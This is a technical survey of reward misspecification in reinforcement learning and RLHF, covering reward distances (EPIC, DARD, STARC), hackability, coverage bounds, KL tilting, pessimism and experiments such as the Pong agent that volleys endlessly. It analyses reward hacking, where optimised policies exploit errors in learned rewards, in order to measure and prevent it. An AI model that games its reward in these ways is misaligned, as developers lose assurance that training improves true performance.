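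Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy and without counting harmless differences. Their measure is called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first cancels any shaping by adjusting each reward function R:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·m̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for moving from s by a random action to a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. Shaping R with a potential also changes m, and the changes cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution, a distribution of transitions that the evaluator chooses. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only in offset, positive scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

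EPIC comes with a regret guarantee. Let K be a number such that neither π* nor π̂ makes any transition, at any time step, more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. For the unnormalised return,

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖r‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖₂ is a measure of the true reward's overall size. The guarantee takes account of underestimation as well as overestimation, since the coverage distribution has to cover both policies. The numbers, however, are very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of just 0.01 then gives a limit of at least 64,000, when no policy can lose more than 20. What one can take from the result is that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, provided that the coverage is adequate.

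Changing the coverage can reverse which reward is judged better, as the two flawed rewards for the A/B/C example show. With only one state, cancelling the shaping just subtracts a constant, so the distance depends only on the correlation.

| | r̂ overrates C | r̂ underrates B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards of A, B, C | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0 |
| Regret | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| On-policy error | 1 | 0 |
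| EPIC distance, training distribution as coverage | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| EPIC distance, uniform coverage | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Under the training distribution C has almost no weight, so the distance depends mainly on the order of A and B. The reward that leads to a return of 0 looks fairly good and the reward that costs 0.1 looks terrible. Uniform coverage puts them in the right order. (The distances are mirror images because the two learned rewards add up to 1 for every action.)

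Gleave and colleagues built a similar trap into their maze. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. They compared it with an ordinary reward model fitted by regression. With coverage from a random policy, Mirage looked better, at a distance of 0.017 from the true reward against 0.036 for the regression model. With coverage from an expert policy, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. But training on Mirage gave a return of −30.4, against −5.47 for the regression model. Only a mixture of random and expert runs showed Mirage to be farther from the true reward, at 0.397 against 0.026. The four learned rewards kept the same ranking under all three choices of coverage, so this sensitivity may be less of a problem for rewards not designed to deceive. Gleave and colleagues recommend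 broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that any test that only queries the reward model, including the rollout method, is informative only about the transitions it visits.

### DARD and STARC

Computing m(s) requires evaluating the reward for moves between randomly paired states, many of which are impossible. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues object that a reward learned for a home robot has no training data on the robot teleporting across a room, so its score for that move is likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the correlation step but takes the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. This keeps most evaluations close to the data on which the reward was fitted.

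Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on a reward fitted by regression had a true return of 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences had 32.8. With random actions for coverage, EPIC put the preference reward slightly nearer to the true reward than the regression reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, with the regression reward at 0.050 and the preference reward at 0.064, and gave the same ranking when a learned model of the arm replaced the simulator. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates.

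Keeping the comparison close to the training data makes DARD's measurement more reliable, but it may leave out states that an optimised policy visits. Skalse and colleagues also point out in *STARC* that DARD has no proven bound on regret.

They wanted a distance with such a limit, and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is their name for a family of them. To calculate one, fix any policy π₀ and replace the reward by

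c(R)(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

where V is the expected discounted reward of π₀ from a given state onwards. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π₀ than to follow π₀ throughout. Shaping drops out, and so does any rearrangement of reward among the possible next states that leaves its average unchanged. One then scales both results to unit size and measures the distance d between them.

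For any two policies π₁ and π₂, if r̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁, r) − J(π₂, r) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(r, r̂)

The maximum and minimum are over all policies' true returns, and U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. The bound covers every change of policy that looks like an improvement during training, not just the final result. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

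Occupancy measures help explain why this works. The return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so each reward function defines a direction in which return rises fastest within the set of achievable occupancy measures. A STARC distance essentially measures the angle between two such directions, whereas on-policy error is measured at a single point in that set.

EPIC fails the same test. Its upper bound on regret is proportional to ‖r‖₂, which can be arbitrarily large even when all policies have almost the same true return. It has no lower bound either. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can have one in every environment. If rewards depend only on the state and the agent's actions don't affect the next state, all policies have the same return, so no error in the reward can cause regret. STARC distances avoid this problem because they take the environment's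 transitions into account, but they have to be recalculated for each environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same form. Even the STARC distance leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. In a continuous environment, they had to estimate the distance from samples and got about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct value is 0 and the maximum is 2. The distances still ranked the test rewards as expected, so in such settings they can be used to rank rewards, but their sizes probably can't be relied on.

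*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. The paper gives 0.5 for unrelated rewards, but with Euclidean distance the value should be about 0.71. On this scale, with a uniformly random π₀, the two flawed rewards in the table have the same distances as under uniform EPIC, 0.99 and 0.17. The 0.17 reflects the undervaluing of B, which on-policy error missed.

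All three distances require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues propose using a stand-in reward fitted to a large human dataset. The learned reward's EPIC distance to the true reward is at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the problem that a sample may contain only a small part of the possible transitions.

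### Unhackability

Skalse and colleagues (2022) define a yes-or-no property of two rewards rather than a distance between them. The rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If r̂ and the true reward are unhackable, no move from one policy in the set to another can raise the learned return while lowering the true return. On-policy error gives no such guarantee about policies that training has not yet produced.

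Hardly any reward meets this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. This again follows from linearity. If two linear functions rise fastest in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and such a step is possible within the set of all policies. Skalse and colleagues' abstract mentions only the constant case, and Laidlaw and colleagues' summary, that r̂ must equal the true reward up to scaling, leaves out shaping.

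Suppose that r̂ scores A, B and C at 0.5, 0.9 and 0. It ranks them correctly, and the policy that maximises it picks B and has zero regret. But a policy that picks B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time has a learned return of 0.63 and a true return of 0.42, while always picking A gives 0.5 under both. Moving from A to the mixture raises the learned return and lowers the true one, so the true and learned rewards form a hackable pair. The measures in this section disagree about this harmless reward. Its on-policy error is 0.3, and its halved STARC distance is 0.15, almost as large as for the reward that underrates B.

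Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to ignore policies that score badly under r̂, or those that behave very randomly, because either restriction leaves a set with room for small steps in every direction. For finite sets of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. For example, a household robot might clean or skip each of three rooms, with a learned reward of 1 per room cleaned. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more than cleaning only the kitchen under the learned reward but less under the true one.

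Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, which means testing it on its own behaviour. They also call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", since a hackable reward may never cause harm in practice.

Fewer rewards count as hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the policy that maximises r̂ has to do worse than a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it for its own guarantee and describes it as less strict than the 2022 one. It also makes the regret decomposition more practical. With the reference policy π_ref in place of π*, the same derivation gives

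J(π_ref, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ E_{d^π_ref}[r − r̂] + E_{d^π̂}[r̂ − r]

If the reference policy supplied the training data, held-out labels on the same scale as r̂ can be used to estimate the underestimation term before the new policy is trained. The overestimation term still depends on which states and actions the new policy visits.

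## From error on the training data to error under the policy

A developer can usually label behaviour only from the training distribution D, because the new policy doesn't exist yet. The average of |r̂ − r| over this behaviour is the training-distribution error. What this error implies about the on-policy error depends on the density ratio d^π(s,a)/D(s,a), which is how many times as often a state-action pair occurs under the policy as in the training data.

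### Two bounds on the on-policy error

Multiplying and dividing by D turns the on-policy error into an average over the training distribution, in which each error counts in proportion to its density ratio:

E_{d^π}[ |r̂ − r| ] = E_D[ (d^π/D) · |r̂ − r| ]

This works only if D gives some weight to every pair that the policy visits. Replacing each density ratio by the largest one gives the density-ratio bound:

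E_{d^π}[ |r̂ − r| ] ≤ max(d^π/D) · E_D[ |r̂ − r| ]

Alternatively, one can apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. This gives the χ² bound:

E_{d^π}[ |r̂ − r| ] ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √( E_D[ (r̂ − r)² ] )

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence of d^π from D, is the average under D of the squared density ratio d^π/D, minus 1. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

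In the A/B/C example, the policy that maximises r̂ always picks C, which has probability 0.001 under D. The largest density ratio is 1,000 and the training-distribution error is 0.001, so the density-ratio bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The χ² divergence is 999 and the root-mean-square training error is √0.001 ≈ 0.032, so the χ² bound is 31.6 × 0.032 ≈ 1. The on-policy error is also 1, and neither bound can be improved here, because all of the error and all of the policy's probability fall on C.

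For a policy that always picks B, the largest density ratio is only 2.5. The density-ratio bound is 0.0025 and the χ² bound is 0.05, while the true on-policy error is 0. Density ratios require no reward labels, so a developer who knew only the ratios and the average error would have good reason to trust B's score but no reason to trust C's.

The χ² bound is less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. Suppose a policy spends one step in 100,000 at a state-action pair that has a probability of one in a billion under D. The largest ratio is then at least 10,000, but this pair adds only 0.1 to χ². However, the χ² bound uses the root-mean-square error, which gives rare large mistakes more weight than the plain average (0.032 rather than 0.001 in the example).

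Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the χ² bound to chatbots that answer each prompt once, with the learned and true rewards both between 0 and 1. They assume that χ² is finite, so the policy may only produce responses that could have occurred in the labelled data. Their bound measures training error against the true reward, which they acknowledge preference labels typically don't reveal. They also show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in answers. If coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 1.67. Labelling more coding questions can reduce this factor, but retraining the policy can't. The answer factor is a worst case over prompts, so a single prompt on which the policy has drifted far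 can determine it.

### Why a small KL divergence is weak reassurance

Chatbot developers usually measure the distance between policies with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead. It is the average of ln(d^π/D) under the policy, measured in nats. The policy that always picks C has a KL divergence from D of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats and a χ² divergence of 999. Because of the logarithm, a policy can make a very rare action much more likely while its KL divergence stays small. For example, a policy within 1 nat of D can pick C 22% of the time, which gives it an on-policy error of 0.22, compared with an error of 0.001 on the training distribution.

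1 + χ² is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so χ² must be large when the KL divergence is large, but it can also be large when the KL divergence is small. The policy that picks C 22% of the time has a χ² of about 48.

For whole responses from a language model, even the KL divergence is large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an earlier report in which the density ratio between a chatbot in training and its starting model averaged more than e²⁵. In the same paper, Ye, Xiong and colleagues calculated an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, the larger of which had supplied the training data for the smaller. If 1 + χ² is e²⁵, its square root is about 270,000, so the χ² bound guarantees an on-policy error below 0.1 only if the root-mean-square training error is below about 4 in 10 million.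 A reward model fitted to human judgements can't achieve an error that small.

The actual error may still be small. The density ratio of a response reflects every difference in wording, and most of those differences probably have little to do with the reward model's errors. But the bounds must hold even if all the errors are on the responses the policy has shifted toward.

### Exponential tilting

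Training on a learned reward does push the policy towards some of its errors. The standard method for chatbots maximises the learned return minus a penalty for distance from a reference policy:

J(π, r̂) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β, often called the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. For a chatbot that answers once, the solution has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

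where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The name for this is exponential tilting. The density ratio of an answer depends only on its learned score (and on Z), so overrated answers gain probability exactly as good ones do. At β = 0.05, overrating an answer by 0.1 multiplies its weight by e² ≈ 7.4.

With D as the reference policy, tilting the A/B/C example gives these results:

| β | Share of C | KL from D, nats | Learned return | True return |
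|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.1% | 0 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.557 | 0.547 |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 0.39 | 0.600 | 0.519 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 5.6 | 0.942 | 0.081 |

The share of C is also the on-policy error. The true return rises at first because the tilt moves probability from A to B. By β = 0.1, it has fallen below the true return of the data the policy started from, at a distance of only 0.39 nats. The learned return rises throughout, even while the true return falls.

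The on-policy error of a tilted policy, unlike that of an arbitrary optimised policy, can be bounded before training. If r̂ lies between 0 and 1, no density ratio exceeds e^(1/β), so the on-policy error is at most e^(1/β) times the training-distribution error, provided that training finds the tilted policy. In the example, this bound is 0.003 at β = 1 and 0.15 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 it is 22, which is too large to be useful.

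Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this problem for a reward model that is a small neural network. They start from the point that low error under the reference policy does not by itself control the value of the tilted policy. They derive a range of acceptable temperatures. Lowering the temperature β gains more reward but amplifies the errors of the learned reward exponentially, and below some temperature the amplified errors outweigh the gain. The range shrinks if the training examples are weighted using a preliminary, imperfect reward model.

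Higuchi and colleagues assume a setting very different from a chatbot's. Inputs are Gaussian random vectors, and the true reward is a polynomial, bounded above, in the input's position along one hidden direction. The labels are ratings with bounded noise rather than comparisons, and the policy is optimised perfectly. A best temperature probably exists in other settings too, since one already appears in a three-action example, but the rates they derive may not carry over.

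In practice, developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses, and they often clip the log of the density ratio at some threshold τ so that a few extreme samples don't destabilise training. Tang and colleagues account for both by bounding the gap between the measured penalised score and the score under the true reward by a sum of three errors. Testing more prompts shrinks the sampling error, but not the reward-shift error (the χ² bound) or the clipping error. In the A/B/C example with τ = 5, a sample of C is penalised as if its log ratio were 5, not 6.9, and an action a million times rarer than C would get the same penalty. Clipping therefore stops the penalty from growing for the large ratios that make χ² large.

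### Coverage and pessimism

Another approach, called pessimism, keeps the policy away from poorly covered behaviour by changing how it is scored. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to offline preference learning, where the developer has only a fixed set of comparisons. They first fit a reward by maximum likelihood, then form a confidence set of all rewards that fit the data nearly as well. They score each policy by the least favourable reward in the set and choose the policy with the highest score.

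A short argument shows what it achieves. Suppose the true reward is in the confidence set. Then the pessimistic score of the chosen policy π̂ is no higher than its true return, and it is at least as high as the pessimistic score of the best policy π*, since π̂ maximises that score. Therefore

regret ≤ J(π*, r) − min J(π*, r′)

where the minimum is over all rewards r′ in the set. (With preference data, one measures all these returns relative to a fixed baseline policy, because comparisons don't determine the level of the reward.) The overestimation term of the regret bound, with its awkward dependence on d^π̂, has disappeared. What remains is an average under d^π*, so the data only have to cover the behaviour of a good policy. They need not cover everything that an optimiser might try.

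Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings between 0 and 1, of which 600 are for A, 399 for B and one for C, with averages of 0.5, 0.6 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% half-widths are 0.06 for A and 0.07 for B. For C the half-width is 1.36, so the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The lowest plausible values are about 0.44, 0.53 and 0, so the pessimistic policy picks B, while a policy that picks the highest average chooses C.

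*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a similar case for preference data to prove that pessimism can succeed where maximum likelihood fails. The data contain a single comparison between two particular actions. If that comparison comes out one way, the policy that maximises the fitted reward picks one of two inferior actions instead of the best one. Its expected loss stays above 0.1, while the pessimistic policy's loss goes to zero.

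How much data pessimism needs depends on how well they cover the target policy. Zhan and colleagues measure this with a single-policy concentrability coefficient, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes out. For a candidate reward r′ and two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, let

Δ = [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − [r′(x,y) − r′(x,y′)]

This is the error of r′ on the difference between the answers. The coefficient is the largest possible value, over all candidate rewards, of

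E[Δ], with y from the target policy and y′ from the baseline / √( E[Δ²] over the labelled pairs )

or zero if that is negative. It shows how badly a reward could misjudge the target policy for a given error on the labelled comparisons. In the A/B/C example, with all reward functions as candidates, both answers in each labelled pair drawn independently from D, and D as the baseline, it works out as √(χ²/2). That is 0.87 for a policy that always picks B and 22 for one that always picks C.

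The coefficient can be much smaller than the density ratios if the candidate rewards are restricted. For example, if every candidate were a multiple of the answer's length, comparisons of short and medium answers would also determine the scores of long ones. Zhan and colleagues prove that some such coverage condition is necessary. They also use lower bounds to show that learning from comparisons of whole runs differs from standard reinforcement learning, where the learner observes the reward of each state-action pair.

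Ye and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without assuming that people's preferences come from a reward function. For a million candidate preference functions and 95% confidence, their formula guarantees a gap to the best policy of at most 0.1 if the number of comparisons is about 54,000 times the coverage coefficient. They argue that this coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" because language models have large density ratios and KL divergences, and they recommend collecting new preferences during training. Large density ratios allow the coefficient to be large but don't make it so, because it also depends on the candidate functions. Still, their conclusion seems plausible for a neural network flexible enough to score unfamiliar responses almost arbitrarily.

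Pessimism also depends on the true reward being in the confidence set. Ye and colleagues assume that the true preference function is among the candidates and that the labels follow it. Pessimism guards against too little data, but it does not correct for biased data. If labellers consistently prefer padded answers, more data will shrink the confidence set around a reward that favours padding, and the pessimistic policy will pad its answers.

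### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, regardless of why r̂ is wrong. The definition's two conditions exclude cases that simpler definitions would include. The first is that r̂ correlates positively with r under the reference policy. This excludes rewards such as −r, which also lowers the true return when optimised but was never a reasonable proxy for r. The second is that the optimised policy has a lower true return than the reference policy, so the developer would have done better not to train. This excludes policies that are merely mediocre.

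Write κ for the correlation, σ and σ̂ for the standard deviations of r and r̂ under the reference policy, and χ² for the divergence of d^π from the reference policy's occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem is that for every policy π that visits only pairs the reference policy also visits,

[J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r)]/σ ≥ (1/κ) · ( [J(π, r̂) − J(π_ref, r̂)]/σ̂ − √((1 − κ²) · χ²) )

In words, the true gain over the reference policy is at least the learned gain minus a penalty for distance, all divided by κ. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward.

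The proof uses Cauchy-Schwarz again. Here z and ẑ are the true and learned rewards, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The difference ẑ − κz is the part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't linearly account for. Under the reference policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 + κ² − 2κ² = 1 − κ². Because that mean is 0, the mean of ẑ − κz under π equals the sum of (d^π − d^π_ref) · (ẑ − κz) over all state-action pairs. Dividing the first factor by √d^π_ref, multiplying the second by it and applying Cauchy-Schwarz shows that this sum is at most √χ² · √(1 − κ²). The average of ẑ under π therefore exceeds κ times the average of z by at most this bound, and rearranging gives the theorem.

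With D as the reference policy, κ is 0.81 in the A/B/C example. The theorem gives the following guarantees, again in standard deviations:

| Policy | Learned gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1.17 | 1.5 | +0.55 | +1.17 |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 6.6 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Always C | 9.00 | 999 | −11.7 | −10.4 |

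"Always B" and the policy tilted at β = 0.1 have nearly the same learned gain, but one is much better than the reference policy and the other is worse. Their χ² values distinguish them.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker correlation does not give a better guarantee, although the factor 1/κ might suggest it does. They prove that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − κ²))/κ times √χ². This multiplier is 0.51 for a correlation of 0.81 and 0.15 for one of 0.3.

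A developer can also train on the right-hand side of the theorem. Dropping constants, the objective is to maximise

J(π, r̂) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̂ · √(1 − κ²)

In the A/B/C example, λ is about 0.030, and the best policy picks B 97.9% of the time and C 2.1%. Its true return is 0.588, compared with 0.539 for the reference policy and about 0.547 for the best exponentially tilted policy. The χ² penalty does better because it penalizes C heavily and the move from A to B only lightly. But at 40% of this λ, the best policy picks C every time.

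### Using the theorem in practice

Developers have to estimate the correlation κ because it depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error of r̂ under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward there, κ is at least 1 − ε. In the A/B/C example, the mean squared error is only 0.001, but the variance of the true reward is only 0.0027, so ε is 0.37 and the lemma guarantees a correlation of at least 0.63. If the reference policy behaves very consistently, even a small error can be large relative to the variance of its true reward.

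An estimate from samples can miss the rare pairs that matter most. A sample of 1,000 labelled actions from D has a 37% chance of containing no C. On such a sample r̂ agrees with r exactly, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula for λ gives a penalty of zero. Without a penalty, the policy learns to choose C.

The crisp-packet robot is an even starker case. The camera reward equals the true reward on everything the bin policy does, so with the bin policy as the reference, κ is 1 and λ is 0. Only the theorem's requirement that the two policies visit the same state-action pairs excludes the rug policy. A developer who set λ by the formula but didn't enforce that requirement would get the rug policy. The requirement also means that the theorem doesn't cover improvements that depend on doing something the reference policy never does.

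Some improvements can't be certified even within the behaviour of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy improves both returns but the guaranteed gain is not positive for any policy. With κ = 0.5, their example is equivalent to a chatbot that receives two kinds of prompt. Two thirds of prompts allow a good answer and a bad one, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The other prompts allow only one answer.

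| Prompt and answer | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two-answer prompt, good answer | 1 | 1 |
| Two-answer prompt, bad answer | −1 | 0 |
| One-answer prompt | 0 | −1 |

A policy that always gives the good answer gains 0.82 standard deviations in true return, but the theorem guarantees only −0.60. The correlation is low mainly because r̂ scores the one-answer prompts too low. That error is harmless because no policy can change those prompts or their answers.

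Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a simple fix for this case is to subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy for that prompt. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The correlation rises to 1 and the guaranteed gain rises to 0.82, which is the actual gain. Preference data don't determine the level of r̂ for each prompt anyway, so for chatbots it seems sensible to calculate κ only after this correction.

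In tasks with many steps, potential-based shaping causes the same problem on a larger scale. The shaped reward in the crisp-packet example leads to the same decisions as the true reward, but their correlation under the bin policy is −0.998, because the shaped reward is high while the robot is fetching the packet and zero afterwards, when the true reward is 1. The shaped reward is therefore not a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. So a low correlation doesn't prove that a reward is bad, and one should probably remove shaping before calculating the correlation, as EPIC and STARC do.

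Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every correlation, however low, there is some task in which maximising the guaranteed gain leads to the best policy under the true reward. They found no general condition that separates favourable tasks from unfavourable ones, but argue from experiments that realistic tasks are often favourable.

### Similar actions, different occupancy

The χ² divergence in the theorem compares occupancy measures. The usual penalty in chatbot training compares action probabilities in each state, which is easier to compute because both policies give those probabilities directly. In tasks with many steps, the two comparisons can differ greatly, as in the insulin simulator, where the effects of slightly smaller doses added up until glucose reached dangerous levels.

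Suppose an agent starts in a good state and, at every step, has a probability p of moving into a bad state that it can never leave. The occupancy of the bad state is

γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

At γ = 0.99, raising p from 0.001 to 0.05 raises this occupancy from 0.09 to 0.83. The agent still acts as before on at least 95% of its steps in the good state. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.15 nats in the good state and zero in the bad state, where they act identically. Averaged over the new policy's discounted time, the action divergence is 0.025 nats. The divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is 1.57 nats, about 60 times as large. A penalty on action divergence is even smaller for an agent that falls into the bad state early, because that agent spends less time in the state where the policies differ.

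Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. They consider penalties based on any f-divergence between action distributions (a broad family that includes KL and χ²), averaged over the run and transformed by any increasing function. For each such penalty and each correlation below 1, they construct a task in which some altered policy has a higher penalised learned return but a lower true return than the reference policy. The key feature of the task is a one-way transition from a state with high true reward to one with high learned reward. The reference policy makes this transition with probability 1 − γ per step, and the altered policy with twice that probability. At γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 1% and 2%, and the share of time spent before the transition falls from a half to about a third. As γ approaches 1, the difference in actions becomes arbitrarily small, but the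 shift in occupancy stays about the same size.

For any averaged action penalty, there is a task with γ close enough to 1 to defeat it. So no such penalty is safe in every task, but one that a developer has tuned to a particular task's horizon might still work there. The result also concerns some policy that improves the penalised objective, which may not be the policy that training produces.

Summing the action divergence over the run, with discounting, narrows the difference. For KL, this total is never smaller than the divergence between the occupancy measures. In the bad-state example, the total is 2.5 nats and the occupancy divergence is 1.57. This holds because the total measures how distinguishable the policies' whole histories are, and the state where a run stops can't distinguish the policies better than the history that led to it. But the total bounds only the KL divergence between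 occupancies, which can be small while the true return falls, as the A/B/C example showed.

For a chatbot that answers once, the mix of prompts is the same for both policies, so it cancels from the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues show that every f-divergence between the occupancy measures then equals the average divergence between the answer distributions. A developer therefore gets an occupancy penalty without extra work, but still has to choose between KL and χ².

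One can also treat each token, or word fragment, as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the summed KL divergence between actions still equals the KL divergence between occupancies. They state this result for deterministic environments, which excludes chatbots that use tools or talk to people, but the equality seems to hold for them too if the state contains the whole transcript. Given the same transcript, a tool's output has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels from the density ratio. The two penalties differ when several histories can lead to the same state, as with a patient's glucose level.

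The equality for tokens applies to KL, which is summed over the tokens of a response, whereas density ratios are multiplied. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable than the reference policy does, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more probable.

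## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In a simulator, the true reward is a function in the program. Researchers can hide it from the agent during training and then use it to score any state-action pair easily. This lets them calculate the training-distribution error, the on-policy error and the true return, which they can rarely do for a physical robot or a chatbot. Control tasks also have many steps, so a policy can gradually move into states unlike those in the training data.

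Christiano and colleagues varied when they collected the labels, and Hu and colleagues varied which behaviour the labels covered. Laidlaw and colleagues restricted the policy without correcting a flawed reward.

### Labels from the start of training only

To test what collecting comparisons throughout training contributes, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation in which they collected them all at the beginning. The number of labels stayed essentially the same, at 700 for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program labelled the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so labelling mistakes can't explain the results.

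Agents trained this way performed poorly. The Pong agent that played endless volleys came from this ablation, and Christiano and colleagues attribute its behavior to the shifting occupancy distribution. An untrained Pong player presumably loses many points and wins few, so clips of its play would show what losing looks like but give little evidence that winning is better than keeping the ball in play.

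On-policy error might not reveal this failure. If the learned reward's only mistake is giving zero for won points, it correctly gives zero for an endless volley. The on-policy error is then zero, and all the regret comes from the underestimation term. Labelling more volleys would not help, but labels collected during training can, because they may include the agent's first successful shots before it settles into volleying.

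Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback during training, not just beforehand. The ablation supports a slightly weaker claim, that clips of an untrained agent are not enough. They did not test a fixed set of clips that included skilled play, which might have worked. Their results with human labels also suggest that coverage matters. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. One possible reason they give for the worse results is that contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the state space.

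### Asking about recent behaviour

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience that it keeps learning from. PEBBLE, a popular method for learning from preferences, also uses stored experience as the source of the clips that people compare. It favours pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ, since these should be the most informative. But selecting pairs this way often works little better than selecting them at random, and Christiano and colleagues found that their version made performance worse in some tasks.

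Hu and colleagues think this happens because many of the selected clips show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. They call this query-policy misalignment and illustrate it with a simple navigation task. An agent has to move across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), changing each coordinate by at most 1 per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. The agent gets only eight comparisons, each between two five-step clips. The clips that PEBBLE chose at random from the buffer, or by disagreement, typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned faster when PEBBLE chose from the most recent clips.

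Hu and colleagues say that the reward learned from recent segments may differ from the true reward, and that it discouraged detours more strictly. Learning may therefore have been faster because this reward was more helpful rather than more accurate.

Their full method, QPA (Query-Policy Alignment), usually takes its questions from the ten most recent trajectories. They tested it on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a scripted judge that always picks the segment with the higher total true reward. The table gives the average true return on Walker-walk, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, with standard deviations over the final evaluations of five runs. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also learns from unlabelled pairs.

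| Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |

With 100 comparisons, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is about four standard errors, assuming the five runs are independent. Its lead over SURF is only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence from so few runs, and that lead nearly disappears at 150 comparisons. On the three robot-arm tasks, QPA succeeded 80%, 65% and 84% of the time, and PEBBLE 74%, 58% and 80%. Most of these success rates have standard deviations of around 40 percentage points, so the results don't show which method is better on these tasks.

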